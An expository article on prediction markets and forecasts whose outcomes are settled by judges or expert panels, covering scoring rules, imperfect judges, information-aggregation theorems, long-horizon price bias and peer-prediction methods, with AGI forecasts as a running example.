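# Forecasts and prediction markets on outcomes decided by expert judgement

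## What a forecast means when a judge decides the outcome

Prediction markets and forecaster pools both turn many people's opinions about the future into one number. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that usually pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the event a 60% chance expects to profit on average by buying below 60 cents or selling above it, so people read the price as a probability. In a forecaster pool, people state their probabilities separately and an organiser combines them with a formula, often a median. The intellectual case for prediction markets goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices bring together knowledge that no central planner could collect.

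Much of the evidence for these methods comes from elections. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, reviews a comparison of 964 polls from the five US presidential races of 1988 to 2004 with the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running set of election markets. The markets were closer to the result than the polls 74% of the time, and their election-eve forecasts missed by an average of 1.33 percentage points.

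Vote counts settled those forecasts. Many questions that people would like to forecast can't be settled by a count, such as whether a published finding is sound or whether an AI system has reached a given level of ability. Somebody has to decide the answer, so a forecast on such a question is a forecast of what they will decide.

### An election and a panel vote

Polymarket, an online prediction market, ran a contract on the 2024 US presidential election. Under the rule published by UMA, whose settlement system Polymarket uses, the contract would pay once the Associated Press, Fox News and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate. If they had not done so by January 20, 2025, it would pay on whoever took office. In mid-October, Fortune (2024) found Donald Trump at 54% on Polymarket and at 54 cents on PredictIt, a rival market. PredictIt traders were also paying 50 cents for Kamala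 Harris. The two prices added up to more than a dollar, so they could not both be probabilities, and reading a price as a probability is only approximate. All three outlets called the race for Trump, so resolution, which means deciding which outcome counts under the written rules, took almost no judgement. The contract paid out around 11 a.m. Eastern time on November 6, by which point trading had reached $3.6 billion, according to Fortune (2024).

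The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In June 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, so the panelists were forecasting their own panel's judgement. If they do agree, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

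Readers can easily forget that such numbers forecast a judge's decision. Another LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of AI. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objects to treating the answers as probabilities of the three scenarios. The objection is logically sound, because a forecast that 23% of a panel will vote for a scenario is compatible with near-certainty that the scenario will not win the vote.

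A forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on who decides whether it has been achieved. The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year, an outcome that OpenAI itself decides. In October 2025 OpenAI said that under its revised agreement with Microsoft, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Simon Willison, a software developer who has tracked the clause, notes that an earlier test was whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Contracts based on a company announcement, a panel's verification and a profit threshold would each need a separate price.

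### Scoring rules

The standard way to reward good forecasts is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by stating the probability they actually believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write scores as penalties, so lower is better; other authors use the opposite sign. Let r be the reported probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (r − y)², so a forecaster who says 0.8 about an event that happens gets a penalty of 0.04. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same forecaster gets −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If the event had not happened, the Brier penalty would have been 0.64 and the logarithmic penalty about 1.61. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic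 penalty grows without limit as a forecaster becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score.

A little algebra shows why honesty pays under the Brier score. If the forecaster's true probability is t, the expected penalty for reporting r is

t(1 − r)² + (1 − t)r² = (r − t)² + t(1 − t).

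The first term on the right is zero only when r equals t. The forecaster cannot change the second term, t(1 − t), which is the penalty that remains when the forecaster knows the exact odds of an uncertain event.

A scoring rule works with a single forecaster but does not produce a common estimate from several, and a betting market needs at least two people who want opposite sides of the same bet. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, combined the two in what he called a market scoring rule. Anyone may replace the current report, and whoever does so receives the score of the new report minus the score of the old one. Suppose a sponsor uses a logarithmic rule scaled by $100 and opens at 0.5. One trader moves the report to 0.7, another moves it back to 0.6, and the event happens. The first trader receives 100 × (ln 0.7 − ln 0.5),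 about $33.65, and the second loses about $15.42. The sponsor pays the difference, $18.23, which is also the cost of a single move from 0.5 to 0.6. The scores of the intermediate reports cancel, so the sponsor's bill depends only on the opening and closing reports. With an opening report of 0.5, it cannot exceed $69.31.

In all of these formulas, y is whatever outcome the judge enters. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a market on whether an agreement would occur, which resolved Yes although public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement had occurred. The traders who had read the evidence correctly were penalized.

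### Pricing an imperfect judge

The underlying quantity is the hard-to-observe fact that people want to know, such as whether a system with the stated ability and cost exists. The judged outcome is the verdict that determines how contracts pay, such as a majority of panelists saying that such a system exists.

Let q be the probability that the underlying quantity holds. Let a be the chance that the judge says yes when it holds, and b the chance that the judge says yes when it does not. A yes can come about in two ways: the quantity holds and the judge recognises it, with probability aq, or the quantity does not hold and the judge says yes anyway, with probability b(1 − q). Leaving aside risk and the cost of tying up money, a contract that pays $1 on a yes is worth

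p = aq + b(1 − q),

and solving for q gives

q = (p − b)/(a − b).

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, a price of 0.45 implies q = 0.35/0.7 = 0.5, so someone who read the price as the probability would underestimate it by five percentage points. The price equals the probability at one third, is too low above that point and is too high below it. A claim with a 2% chance of being true would trade at 11.4 cents, of which 9.8 cents come from the chance of a mistaken yes. However strong the evidence becomes, the correct price before the verdict stays between 10 and 80 cents unless traders learn something about the judge.

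Epidemiologists have used the same algebra since 1978 to estimate the share of people who have a disease from the share who test positive. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people in a separate validation study. When a judge decides the outcome of a forecast, uncertainty about the judge's error rates can easily outweigh all other sources of uncertainty in the same way.

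The verdict also leaves some doubt about whether the quantity really holds. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula for the probability that it does after a yes, which is aq/p. In the worked example that is 0.4/0.45, or 89%. With the same judge and a rarer outcome, q = 0.05, it drops to 30%, so most yes verdicts would be wrong. A contract on an unlikely event can therefore pay out correctly under its rules even though the payout is weak evidence that the event happened.

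### What a score rewards

Even a forecaster who knows the underlying fact for certain cannot expect a perfect Brier score if they cannot foresee the judge's mistakes. When the quantity holds, their best forecast of the verdict is 0.8, and the expected score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. When it does not hold, their best forecast is 0.1, and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If they instead reported what they knew, 1 or 0, their expected scores would be worse, at 0.20 and 0.10. The scoring rule is still proper, but it elicits honest beliefs about the verdict rather than about the underlying fact.

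The incentive to investigate the fact also shrinks. With q = 0.5, a forecaster who knows only the base rates forecasts 0.45 and expects a penalty of 0.2475. Learning the fact reduces the expected penalty to 0.125, a gain of 0.1225, compared with 0.25 under a perfect judge. The gain from knowing the fact is proportional to (a − b)², here 0.49. A forecaster who learns only how the judge will rule can reduce the penalty to zero, a gain of 0.2475, which is about twice the gain from learning the fact.

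If the judge's error rates are known, the score can be corrected for them. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, construct a score whose average, over the judge's mistakes, equals the score the forecaster would have received against the truth. For the judge above, a forecast of 1 would take a Brier penalty of −0.29 (a small bonus) after a yes and 1.14 after a no. When the quantity holds, these penalties average to zero, as they should for a correct and certain forecast. The correction makes single scores noisier, and the noise grows as a and b approach each other. When a equals b, the formula divides by zero. The verdict then carries no information about the quantity, so no scoring scheme based on that verdict alone can measure the forecast's accuracy.

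### When nobody knows the error rates

The price alone does not determine q, the probability that the claim is true, because the price also depends on a and b, the probabilities that the judge rules yes when the claim is true and when it is false. Plausible values of a and b can give very different values of q. A price of 0.45 implies q = 0.5 if a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, but 0.23 if the judge is generous (a = 0.95, b = 0.3) and 0.73 if the judge is strict (a = 0.6, b = 0.05).

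The price does rule out some error rates for the judge. Edwards and colleagues point out that incompatible error rates can be detected because they produce an estimate below 0 or above 1. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the LEAP median of 80% gives q = 1. So anyone who accepts that 80%, and is less than certain that AGI will exist by 2100, has to believe that the panel would recognise it more than 80% of the time. Within these bounds, epidemiologists either measure the error rates on cases where the truth is known or repeat the calculation over a plausible range of rates. Most judged forecasts allow only the second method, because the truth is hard to observe. Researchers can more easily measure how often judges disagree with one another.

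Traders may also disagree about the judge, so a trade between them need not reflect a disagreement about the fact. Suppose two traders both think q = 0.5. One expects a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 and values the contract at 45 cents, while the other expects a = 0.6 and b = 0.02 and values it at 31 cents. They will trade with each other even though they agree about the fact. Conversely, a third trader who thinks q = 0.7 and expects a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 also values the contract at 45 cents, and so has no reason to trade with the first, although their estimates of q differ by 20 percentage points.

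The price in such a market depends on its participants' money and attitudes to risk. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) shows that the price converges to a geometric mean of beliefs under one standard model of risk aversion, and cites earlier work that finds a wealth-weighted average under another. The economist Charles Manski objected in 2006 that with risk-neutral traders the price only bounds the average belief. Even if the price is a plain average of how the two traders who agree on q = 0.5 value the contract, it can mislead an observer. That average is 38 cents, and an observer who inverts it with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 gets q = 0.4, which neither trader believes.

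A long wait for the verdict also distorts prices. A trader who thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 60 expects to make ten cents whether it settles tomorrow or in five years, but over five years other investments look better. Maresca explains how this pushes prices toward 50%, and reports that an earlier analysis of trades on the defunct exchange Intrade found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. His own simulation, with language models as traders and a two-year horizon, found a bias of only 0.72 points. The simulation holds information constant, which is impossible with real trading records, but its traders may be more patient than people with real money at stake. With a − b = 0.7, a five-point error in the price becomes a seven-point error in q.

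### Three questions of reliability

The formula separates three things that people tend to run together when they say that a forecast is reliable.

One question is whether the aggregate forecast combines what different people know, which a market can fail to do even with a perfect judge. Theorems state conditions under which trading brings scattered private information into the price. Laboratory experiments test this most directly, because the experimenter hands out the information and can calculate what a fully informed price would be. Randomised comparisons of markets with polls and other ways of combining forecasts show which method does better on the same questions.

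Another question is whether the aggregate predicts the verdict, which concerns p alone. The evidence comes from field studies that compare forecasts with experts' decisions and from the records of real-money markets and AI capability forecasts. It is comparatively plentiful because verdicts are public, but it is easy to read too much into it. A market could be perfectly calibrated, with 45% of its 45-cent contracts ending in a yes, while the quantity held in 23% of those cases or in 73%.

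Whether the verdict tracks the quantity depends on a and b. The best evidence would come from cases where the truth emerges later and can be compared with the verdict, but those are rare. Studies of how AI evaluators' choices affect measured capability help, since they show a verdict changing while the system stays the same. Studies of judges' consistency also help, mainly by exposing errors, since at least one judge must be wrong when two give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the judges are right. At q = 0.5, two independent judges with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 would agree in 75% of cases, while two judges who shared a mistaken criterion would agree in all of them.

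## When trading pools private information, in theory

Hayek claimed that prices bring scattered knowledge together, and the usual explanation is arbitrage. If a contract costs 40 cents and a trader knows it will pay a dollar, she keeps buying until the price is close to a dollar, and everyone watching the price learns roughly what she knew. This works well when somebody knows the answer, or when every trader is too small to worry about moving the price. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) studies the harder case of a few large traders who each know only part of the answer. If one trader knows everything about half of a company and another knows everything about the other half, neither can tell whether the shares are mispriced, so it isn't obvious that anyone will correct the price.

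### Ostrovsky's theorem

The model has a finite list of possible states of the world, and the contract pays a fixed amount in each. Each trader's information is a division of the states into groups (a partition), and the trader learns only which group contains the true state. All traders start with the same probabilities over the states (a common prior), care only about expected profit, and plan ahead. Their combined information is enough to identify the true state. They trade through a market scoring rule, taking turns to replace the current report, and they have infinitely many turns before trading closes. Ostrovsky proves the same result for a model closer to a stock exchange, with dealers and with people who trade at random.

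Whether trading pools private information depends on whether traders can all agree on a contract's expected value before they have pooled what they know. A contract is non-separable if, under some prior, all traders give it the same expected value whatever their private information, although its actual value is still uncertain. Once the price equals that expected value, no trader has a reason to change it. If no such prior exists, the contract is separable.

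Ostrovsky proved that if a contract is separable, its price converges to its value given everything the traders jointly know. This holds under every prior and in every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no trader could gain by changing only their own). For any non-separable contract, there is some prior and some equilibrium in which the price does not converge to that value.

The proof of the positive half uses a hypothetical outsider who shares the common prior and sees only the reports. The outsider's probabilities change with each report, but the expected change is always zero, so they must eventually settle. Suppose they settle while the contract's value is still uncertain. Because the contract is separable, some trader could then expect to make at least a fixed profit by correcting the price, however late it is. But the sponsor's loss is capped, so the profit traders still expect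 to earn in equilibrium has to shrink toward zero. Some trader would therefore have to keep passing up the fixed profit, which equilibrium rules out.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) explain in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that without the sponsor's subsidy, rational risk-neutral traders with a common prior would not trade at all, even if they knew very different things. An offer to sell is evidence that the contract is worth less than the asking price, so nobody accepts it. Unsubsidised markets depend on people who trade for other reasons.

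### Two coins

The standard example of trading failing to pool information comes from John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis in 1982. Alice and Bob each privately see one of two fair coin flips, and a contract pays $1 if the coins match. Whether Alice sees heads or tails, Bob's coin has a 1/2 chance of matching hers. She reports 0.5 either way, so Bob learns nothing from her, and she learns nothing from him for the same reason. The price stays at 50 cents however long they trade, although they would know the answer if they compared coins.

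Now suppose that each coin lands heads 60% of the time, and that both traders know this. Before anyone looks, the chance of a match is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Alice reports 0.6 if she sees heads and 0.4 if she sees tails. Bob can tell from her report how her coin landed, so he knows whether the coins match and moves the price to 1 or 0. Honest reports reveal the answer if the coins are even slightly biased, so the failure depends on the coins being exactly fair.

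Ostrovsky makes the same point about non-separable contracts generally. For almost every prior, trading under a market scoring rule pools the information in any equilibrium where traders don't randomise. He leaves open what happens when they do. The example is still relevant in practice, because a near-tie in a real market could look like an exact tie for a long time. With coins that land heads 51% of the time, Alice reports either 51 or 49 cents, and Bob has to tell these apart while other people move the price for their own reasons.

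Exchanging forecasts can also pool only part of the experts' private information. *A Note on Prediction Markets* (Dawid and Mortera, 2018) gives an example in which one expert sees a multiplier and the other sees a measurement, which equals the unknown quantity times the multiplier, plus noise. If the multiplier is 2 and the measurement is 3, someone who saw both would estimate the quantity at 1.2. By exchanging forecasts, the experts learn the sizes of the two numbers but not whether their signs match, so they settle on even odds that the quantity is near 1.2 or near −1.2.

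Dawid and Mortera show that the problem remains when the prior for the unknown quantity is not centred on zero, and conclude that it doesn't depend on symmetry. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because their modified example still treats positive and negative multipliers as equally likely. If the multiplier tended to be positive, the second expert's forecast would reveal the sign of the measurement, and the first expert could work out the rest. So this failure also needs an exact symmetry, though a less obvious one than a fair coin's.

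Without such symmetries, trading can combine private information in ways that averaging forecasts cannot. Dawid and Mortera fit a statistical model to data on 82 cars from 1993 and give one imaginary expert eleven features of a car and the other nine different ones. For one car, the experts' separate price forecasts are 40.62 and 30.63 (in thousands of dollars), which average 35.62. When they take turns forecasting and learn from each other's forecasts, both reach 39.74 by the tenth round, the same forecast that someone with all twenty features would make.

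### Contracts on a judge's standard

Suppose that a contract pays $1 if an AI system's capability reaches a judge's standard, and that the capability is a sum of pieces, of which each trader knows one. Ostrovsky shows that a contract is separable whenever its payoff depends only on a sum of the traders' signals and never falls as the sum rises. A payoff that jumps from 0 to 1 at the standard meets this condition. If the standard is also uncertain and one trader knows it, it enters the sum with a minus sign, because the contract pays when capability minus standard is at least zero. Trading then pools knowledge of the judge in the same way as knowledge of the system.

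Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues (2005), in *Computation in a Distributed Information Market*, reached a matching result with a simpler model, in which each trader holds one bit of information and bids honestly. They found that the price reaches the right answer under every prior if and only if the payoff is a weighted threshold function, meaning the contract pays exactly when a weighted sum of the bits reaches a set level. With n traders, the price gets there in at most n rounds, though for some threshold contracts it takes at least n/2 rounds.

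Their argument is by contradiction. Suppose the price of a threshold contract is stuck at 40 cents and every trader agrees with it. Then no trader's bit changes that trader's estimate, so each bit is as likely to be 1 when the contract pays as when it doesn't. The weighted sum of the bits therefore has the same average in both cases. But the contract pays only when the sum reaches the threshold, so the sum's average must be higher when the contract pays. This contradiction means the price can't be stuck. The argument doesn't apply to the matching coins, because their contract pays on zero heads or two heads but not on one.

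A contract on a middle category has the same problem. For example, a contract might pay if a panel describes AI progress as "moderate" rather than "slow" or "rapid". If the panel would say "slow" after no breakthroughs, "moderate" after one and "rapid" after two, the contract pays only if there is exactly one. Two traders who each know about one possible breakthrough are then in the position of Alice and Bob. The organiser can avoid this by running separate contracts on "at least moderate" and "rapid", each of which pays if the number of breakthroughs reaches a threshold, and subtracting the second price from the first to get a price for "moderate".

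Definitions that combine several thresholds can fail too. The AGI definition used by the LEAP panel requires a system to succeed at 90% of tasks in every occupation, which is a threshold within each occupation and not a single threshold overall. For a small version, take two coding tests and two science tests, and a judge who wants at least one pass in each subject. Four traders each know one result. They all believe that four patterns are equally likely:

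| Tests passed | Verdict |
|---|---|
| First coding, first science | Yes |
| Second coding, second science | Yes |
| Both coding, no science | No |
| Both science, no coding | No |

A trader who knows that the system passed the first coding test is still left with one possible yes pattern and one possible no pattern. The same is true for every trader and every result, so the price stays at 50 cents even though the four traders' combined information determines the verdict. Trading can therefore fail to pool information even when, as here, passing another test can never hurt the system. Ostrovsky notes in a set of slides that payoffs which rise with every trader's signal are always separable with two traders, but not necessarily with more.

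These failures again need an exact tie, so they justify preferring simple thresholds but not distrusting every complicated contract. A majority vote is safe if each trader knows how one panelist will vote, because the outcome depends only on the vote total. But whether a contract is separable depends on who knows what, which the organiser usually cannot find out. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2026) shows that very few contracts are guaranteed to be separable regardless of what each trader knows. A yes/no contract qualifies only if it pays in a single state, or in every state but one.

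Even when trading pools all the traders' information, the price converges only to the expected verdict. With the previous section's judge, who recognises only 80% of true claims, perfect pooling can't raise the price above 80 cents unless traders learn more about the judge. Or suppose the traders jointly know that a system would score 70, and they all consider the judge's standard equally likely to lie anywhere between 60 and 80. The price converges to 50 cents and stays there until someone learns more about the standard. Someone who sees only the price can't distinguish this case, where trading has pooled everything, from the fair-coin example, where it has pooled nothing.

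### Why traders wait

Ostrovsky's theorem describes where the price ends up, but people usually want a forecast well before the market closes. Chen and colleagues show that how soon traders reveal what they know depends on how their signals are related. In one of their examples, a market forecasts whether a manufacturer used good or bad materials. A product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials were good and a 10% chance if they were bad. Each customer knows only whether their own product broke.

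Suppose both kinds of materials are initially equally likely, and the market uses a logarithmic scoring rule scaled by $100. A customer whose product broke lowers the probability of good materials from 50% to 9% and expects to earn $38.85. A second customer with a broken product can then lower it only from 9% to 1% and expects to earn $6.26. Their evidence overlaps, so trading first is more profitable. Chen and colleagues prove that betting honestly and immediately is the only equilibrium when signals are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed, as they are here.

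The coins that land heads 60% of the time create the opposite incentive. Under the same scoring rule, with an opening report of 0.52, the first person to report earns $1.93 on average, while the second, who knows the answer, earns $67.30. If Alice goes first but has another turn after Bob's only turn, she does better to leave the price unchanged until Bob has reported and then earn the larger sum herself.

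Chen and colleagues, whose paper incorporates earlier work by Dimitrov and Sami, prove that honest betting is not an equilibrium when traders' signals are independent of one another to begin with, as the coins are. Traders may wait, or they may bluff by betting against their own information, then profit from the mistakes of those who believed them. With unlimited turns, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades. *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, by Gao, Zhang and Chen, studies markets with a fixed number of turns and describes traders as racing to delay. If one trader's last turn comes after another's, the later trader reveals nothing until the other has finished. The information still comes out by the close, but the price reflects little of it before then.

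A judged outcome can involve both kinds of signal. Traders who have read different studies relevant to whether a finding is sound have overlapping evidence, like the customers, and should bet early. Traders who each know how one panelist will vote have signals more like the coins. Chen and colleagues use voters in an election as an example of independent signals. A market that depends mainly on inside knowledge of a panel may therefore be least informative early, when a forecast would be most useful.

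Chen and colleagues propose paying less for later revisions. In their model, the price then converges exponentially to the value implied by all the traders' information combined. But these traders have all their information from the start. On a question that stays open for years, the same discount would also reduce the reward for bringing in new evidence.

### When information costs money

Traders often have to spend time or money to get information. Galanis and Mikhalishchev extend Ostrovsky's model by letting traders buy a signal before each report. They compare the market with a poll that averages the traders' opinions after they have received their information. As information gets cheaper, the poll improves gradually, but the market can switch abruptly, at a particular cost, from sometimes failing to pool information to pooling all of it in every equilibrium. This takes only one trader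 who finds it worth buying a signal to break a tie, because the others can learn from the resulting trade.

If a contract pays a different amount in every state, cheap enough information guarantees pooling no matter who trades. Yes/no contracts pay the same amount in many states, and with most of them pooling can fail at any information cost above zero. For example, suppose a contract pays if two coins match, and the coins are individually fair but match 99.9% of the time. Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other, and both report 99.9% whatever they see. Under a quadratic scoring rule scaled by $100, learning whether the coins match would earn one of them an extra 10 cents on average, so neither would pay 20 cents to find out. If the price were 50 cents, the same knowledge would be worth $25. For any cost above zero, the chance of a match can be close enough to 100% that nobody will pay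 to learn the answer. Failures of this kind do little harm, since the price is already almost right.

An unreliable judge causes a more serious problem. In the previous section's example, learning how the judge will rule was worth about twice as much as learning the truth. If both inquiries cost the same, a trader may profit more by investigating the judge than the claim. The price could then be an excellent forecast of the verdict without reflecting any new research on the claim.

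### When traders simply disagree

In all of these models, traders disagree only because they have seen different information. Yu and colleagues contrast these models with a second line of research, in which traders have the same information but start from different priors. Learning from prices does not make those traders agree, and Manski's objection that the price only bounds their average belief applies here.

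Suppose risk-neutral traders with equal budgets stake everything on yes if they think the probability is above the price, and everything on no if they think it is below. At a price of 60 cents, the yes side puts up 60% of the money and the no side 40%, so the price settles there when 60% of traders think the probability is above 60%. Their average belief could be anywhere from about 36%, if the optimists are barely above 60% and everyone else is at zero, to about 84%, if the optimists are certain and everyone else is barely below 60%.

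Suppose that 100 traders have equal budgets, and 60 of them think an event has a 65% chance of happening while the other 40 think it has a 10% chance. Their average belief is 43%, but the price in Manski's model is 60 cents. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied to Manski in 2006 that risk-averse traders would not stake everything. If traders have logarithmic utility, a standard model of risk aversion, the price equals the average belief weighted by budgets, which here is 43 cents. For exponential utility, Yu and colleagues derive a geometric mean, which gives about 38 cents if the traders are equally risk-averse and the market maker's starting position is ignored. They also cite a result that risk-neutral traders with limited budgets bring a logarithmic scoring-rule market to the median belief, which here is 65 cents.

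So the same hundred people could produce a price anywhere from 38 to 65 cents, depending on their attitudes to risk and the design of the market. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that a price can equal the average belief under plausible assumptions, but an observer can rarely check whether those assumptions hold. All of these formulas give similar answers when beliefs are close together, so the choice between them matters most when traders fall into opposing camps, as they might over whether a panel will ever declare that AGI exists. A forecaster pool has an advantage because the organiser sees every forecast and chooses the formula.

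Traders who share a prior can also fail to pool their information if they dislike unknown odds. Galanis and Mikhalishchev cite theoretical and experimental work in which this happens even with separable contracts.

### Money tied up for years

The models above ignore what traders could earn elsewhere while they wait for a verdict. Suppose everyone agrees that a contract settling in two years has a 20% chance of paying $1, and that safe savings earn 4% a year, or about 8.2% over the two years. Buying yes beats saving only if the price is below 18.5 cents. Betting on no costs a dollar minus the price and pays 80 cents on average, so it beats saving only if the price is above 26 cents. Between those prices, a risk-neutral trader has no reason to push the price toward 20 cents.

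The range extends further above 20 cents than below it because betting no ties up more money. Maresca credits a 2012 analysis by Antweiler for identifying this asymmetry, which pushes prices toward 50%. The range widens quickly as the time to settlement increases. It runs from 31 to 92 cents for a contract that has an 80% chance of paying and settles in 24 years, roughly the wait until the LEAP panel's median date for agreement on AGI.

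The simplest remedy is to pay interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, and Maresca puts their rates at 3.25% and 4%. In his simulated markets of ten traders each, extending the horizon from four days to two years cut the share of their wealth that traders held in the market from 75% to 17%. Paying interest raised that share to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. Another remedy is to pay traders without waiting for an outcome.

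There was little accuracy to restore, however, since the simulated bias was under one percentage point, compared with about 6 points in Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model. The simulated traders had unusually good evidence, because each had seen 200 random draws from the true probability, which was always 5% or 95%. Traders guessing at a panel's decision decades from now have far less, and interest may do less to persuade them to take part. The platforms also calculate interest on a position's current market value. Someone who buys $500 of contracts and sees the price halve earns interest on $250, so the scheme pays least to traders who turn out to be right after years of disagreeing with the market.

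## Paying for forecasts when the true outcome is never seen

Paying interest on open positions reduces the cost of a long wait, but some questions never get an outcome. If a country adopts a health policy, nobody will observe how many people would have died without it. An outcome can also be observable but useless as a basis for payment. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of an admissions committee member with an effective veto, who can always make her rating of a candidate match the outcome by voting no.

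When the true outcome is never seen, an organiser can pay people by comparing their answers with one another, which economists call peer prediction. The obvious version, which pays people for agreeing, gives them a reason to hide what they know.

### Paying for agreement

Miller and colleagues imagine a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, 85% of buyers like it, and if it is bad, 45% do. A buyer who dislikes it should suspect that it is bad but still give the next buyer a 54% chance of liking it. If the organiser pays her a dollar for matching the next buyer's rating, she does better by saying she liked it. Every other unhappy buyer has the same incentive, so bad experiences never show up in the ratings.

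Probability forecasts have the same problem. Suppose everyone starts with a 0.7 probability that a claim is true, and each participant privately sees a "yes" or "no" signal that is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, someone who saw "yes" should believe the claim with probability 0.49/0.58, or 0.845, and someone who saw "no" should believe it with probability 0.5. Suppose also that the organiser uses a proper scoring rule to pay each participant for closeness to another's forecast, which they can't see. Each participant does best by reporting the forecast they expect from the other. If the other reports honestly, that is 0.72 after a "yes" and 0.67 after a "no". But the other participant has the same incentive to adjust their report, and allowing for that changes the best reports to 0.703 and 0.696. Each further round of this reasoning brings both reports closer to 0.7, the probability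 everyone started with. This is why *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes payment for agreement as eliciting only common knowledge.

Participants may also answer without looking at the evidence. If all buyers say they liked the product, their answers always match, and anyone who answers differently loses a dollar. Giving identical answers is therefore an equilibrium, even though the answers contain no information. Honest buyers would match only 62.5% of the time, so this equilibrium pays better than honesty, and nobody has to try the product.

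### Peer prediction with a known prior

Miller and colleagues propose scoring what each rating implies about the next one. The organiser has to know the prior and the two percentages, 85% and 45%. From these, the organiser calculates that the next buyer has a 54% chance of liking the product if the current buyer reports disliking it, and a 71% chance if she reports liking it. The organiser treats that probability as the current buyer's forecast and uses a proper scoring rule to score it against the next buyer's report.

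A buyer who disliked the product has an expected logarithmic score of 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46, or −0.69, if she reports honestly. If she says she liked it, her expected score is 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29, or −0.75. Her report in effect chooses between two forecasts, and her expected score is higher with the one she believes. The method works whenever different experiences imply different forecasts of the next report, and the organiser can add a constant to every payment so that nobody ends up paying.

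The incentive to try the product is weak, though. A buyer who says she liked it without trying it averages −0.656, compared with −0.632 if she tries it and reports honestly. If trying it takes a dollar's worth of effort, the organiser has to offer about $41 per point to make it worthwhile. The empty equilibrium also remains. If everyone always says they liked the product, each buyer scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is much better than the honest average.

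When buyers report one after another and each is scored on how well her report predicts the next, the last buyer has no report to predict. She has no reason to be honest, so the buyer before her has none either, and the problem can spread back to the first buyer. Miller and colleagues suggest hiding the last three reports until all three are in, then scoring them in a circle, each against one of the others.

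If the buyers are honest, the organiser learns about their experiences. To infer the product's quality from those experiences, the organiser also needs the 85% and the 45%, which play the same role as the judge's a and b in the first section. Past reviews can show how often buyers agree with one another, but not which products were really good.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for choosing answer k is

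ln(x_k / y_k),

where x_k is the share of people who chose it and y_k is the geometric mean of the predicted shares. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions, and is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Honest answers have a higher expected score because people's own experience is evidence about everyone else's. In the product example, a buyer who disliked the product predicts that 46% of buyers will say they disliked it, while one who liked it predicts 29%. The buyer who disliked it therefore expects the crowd to underestimate how common her answer is. In a large crowd, she expects to score 0.15 for saying she disliked the product and −0.19 for saying she liked it. The argument assumes that respondents share a prior, but the organiser doesn't need to know it.

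If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, both scores are zero. Honest answers earn an average of about 0.08 in the example, but if the two scores have equal weight, the penalties for imperfect predictions cancel this exactly. The organiser has to give predictions less weight for the group to earn more by answering honestly than by all giving the same answer.

Peker's *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* turns a similar idea into a trade. Participants buy or sell one unit of an asset whose value depends on the share of people who answer "yes", at a price equal to the share expected beforehand. If "yes" means liking the product and 65% are expected to say it, the price is 65 cents. A participant who liked the product expects the asset to be worth 71 cents and buys, while one who disliked it expects 54 cents and sells. Peker finds an equilibrium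 in which people pay for information and trade on it honestly, and reports two supporting experiments. But if buying the asset counts as answering "yes", a group that agreed to buy whether or not they liked the product would each pay 65 cents for an asset worth a dollar.

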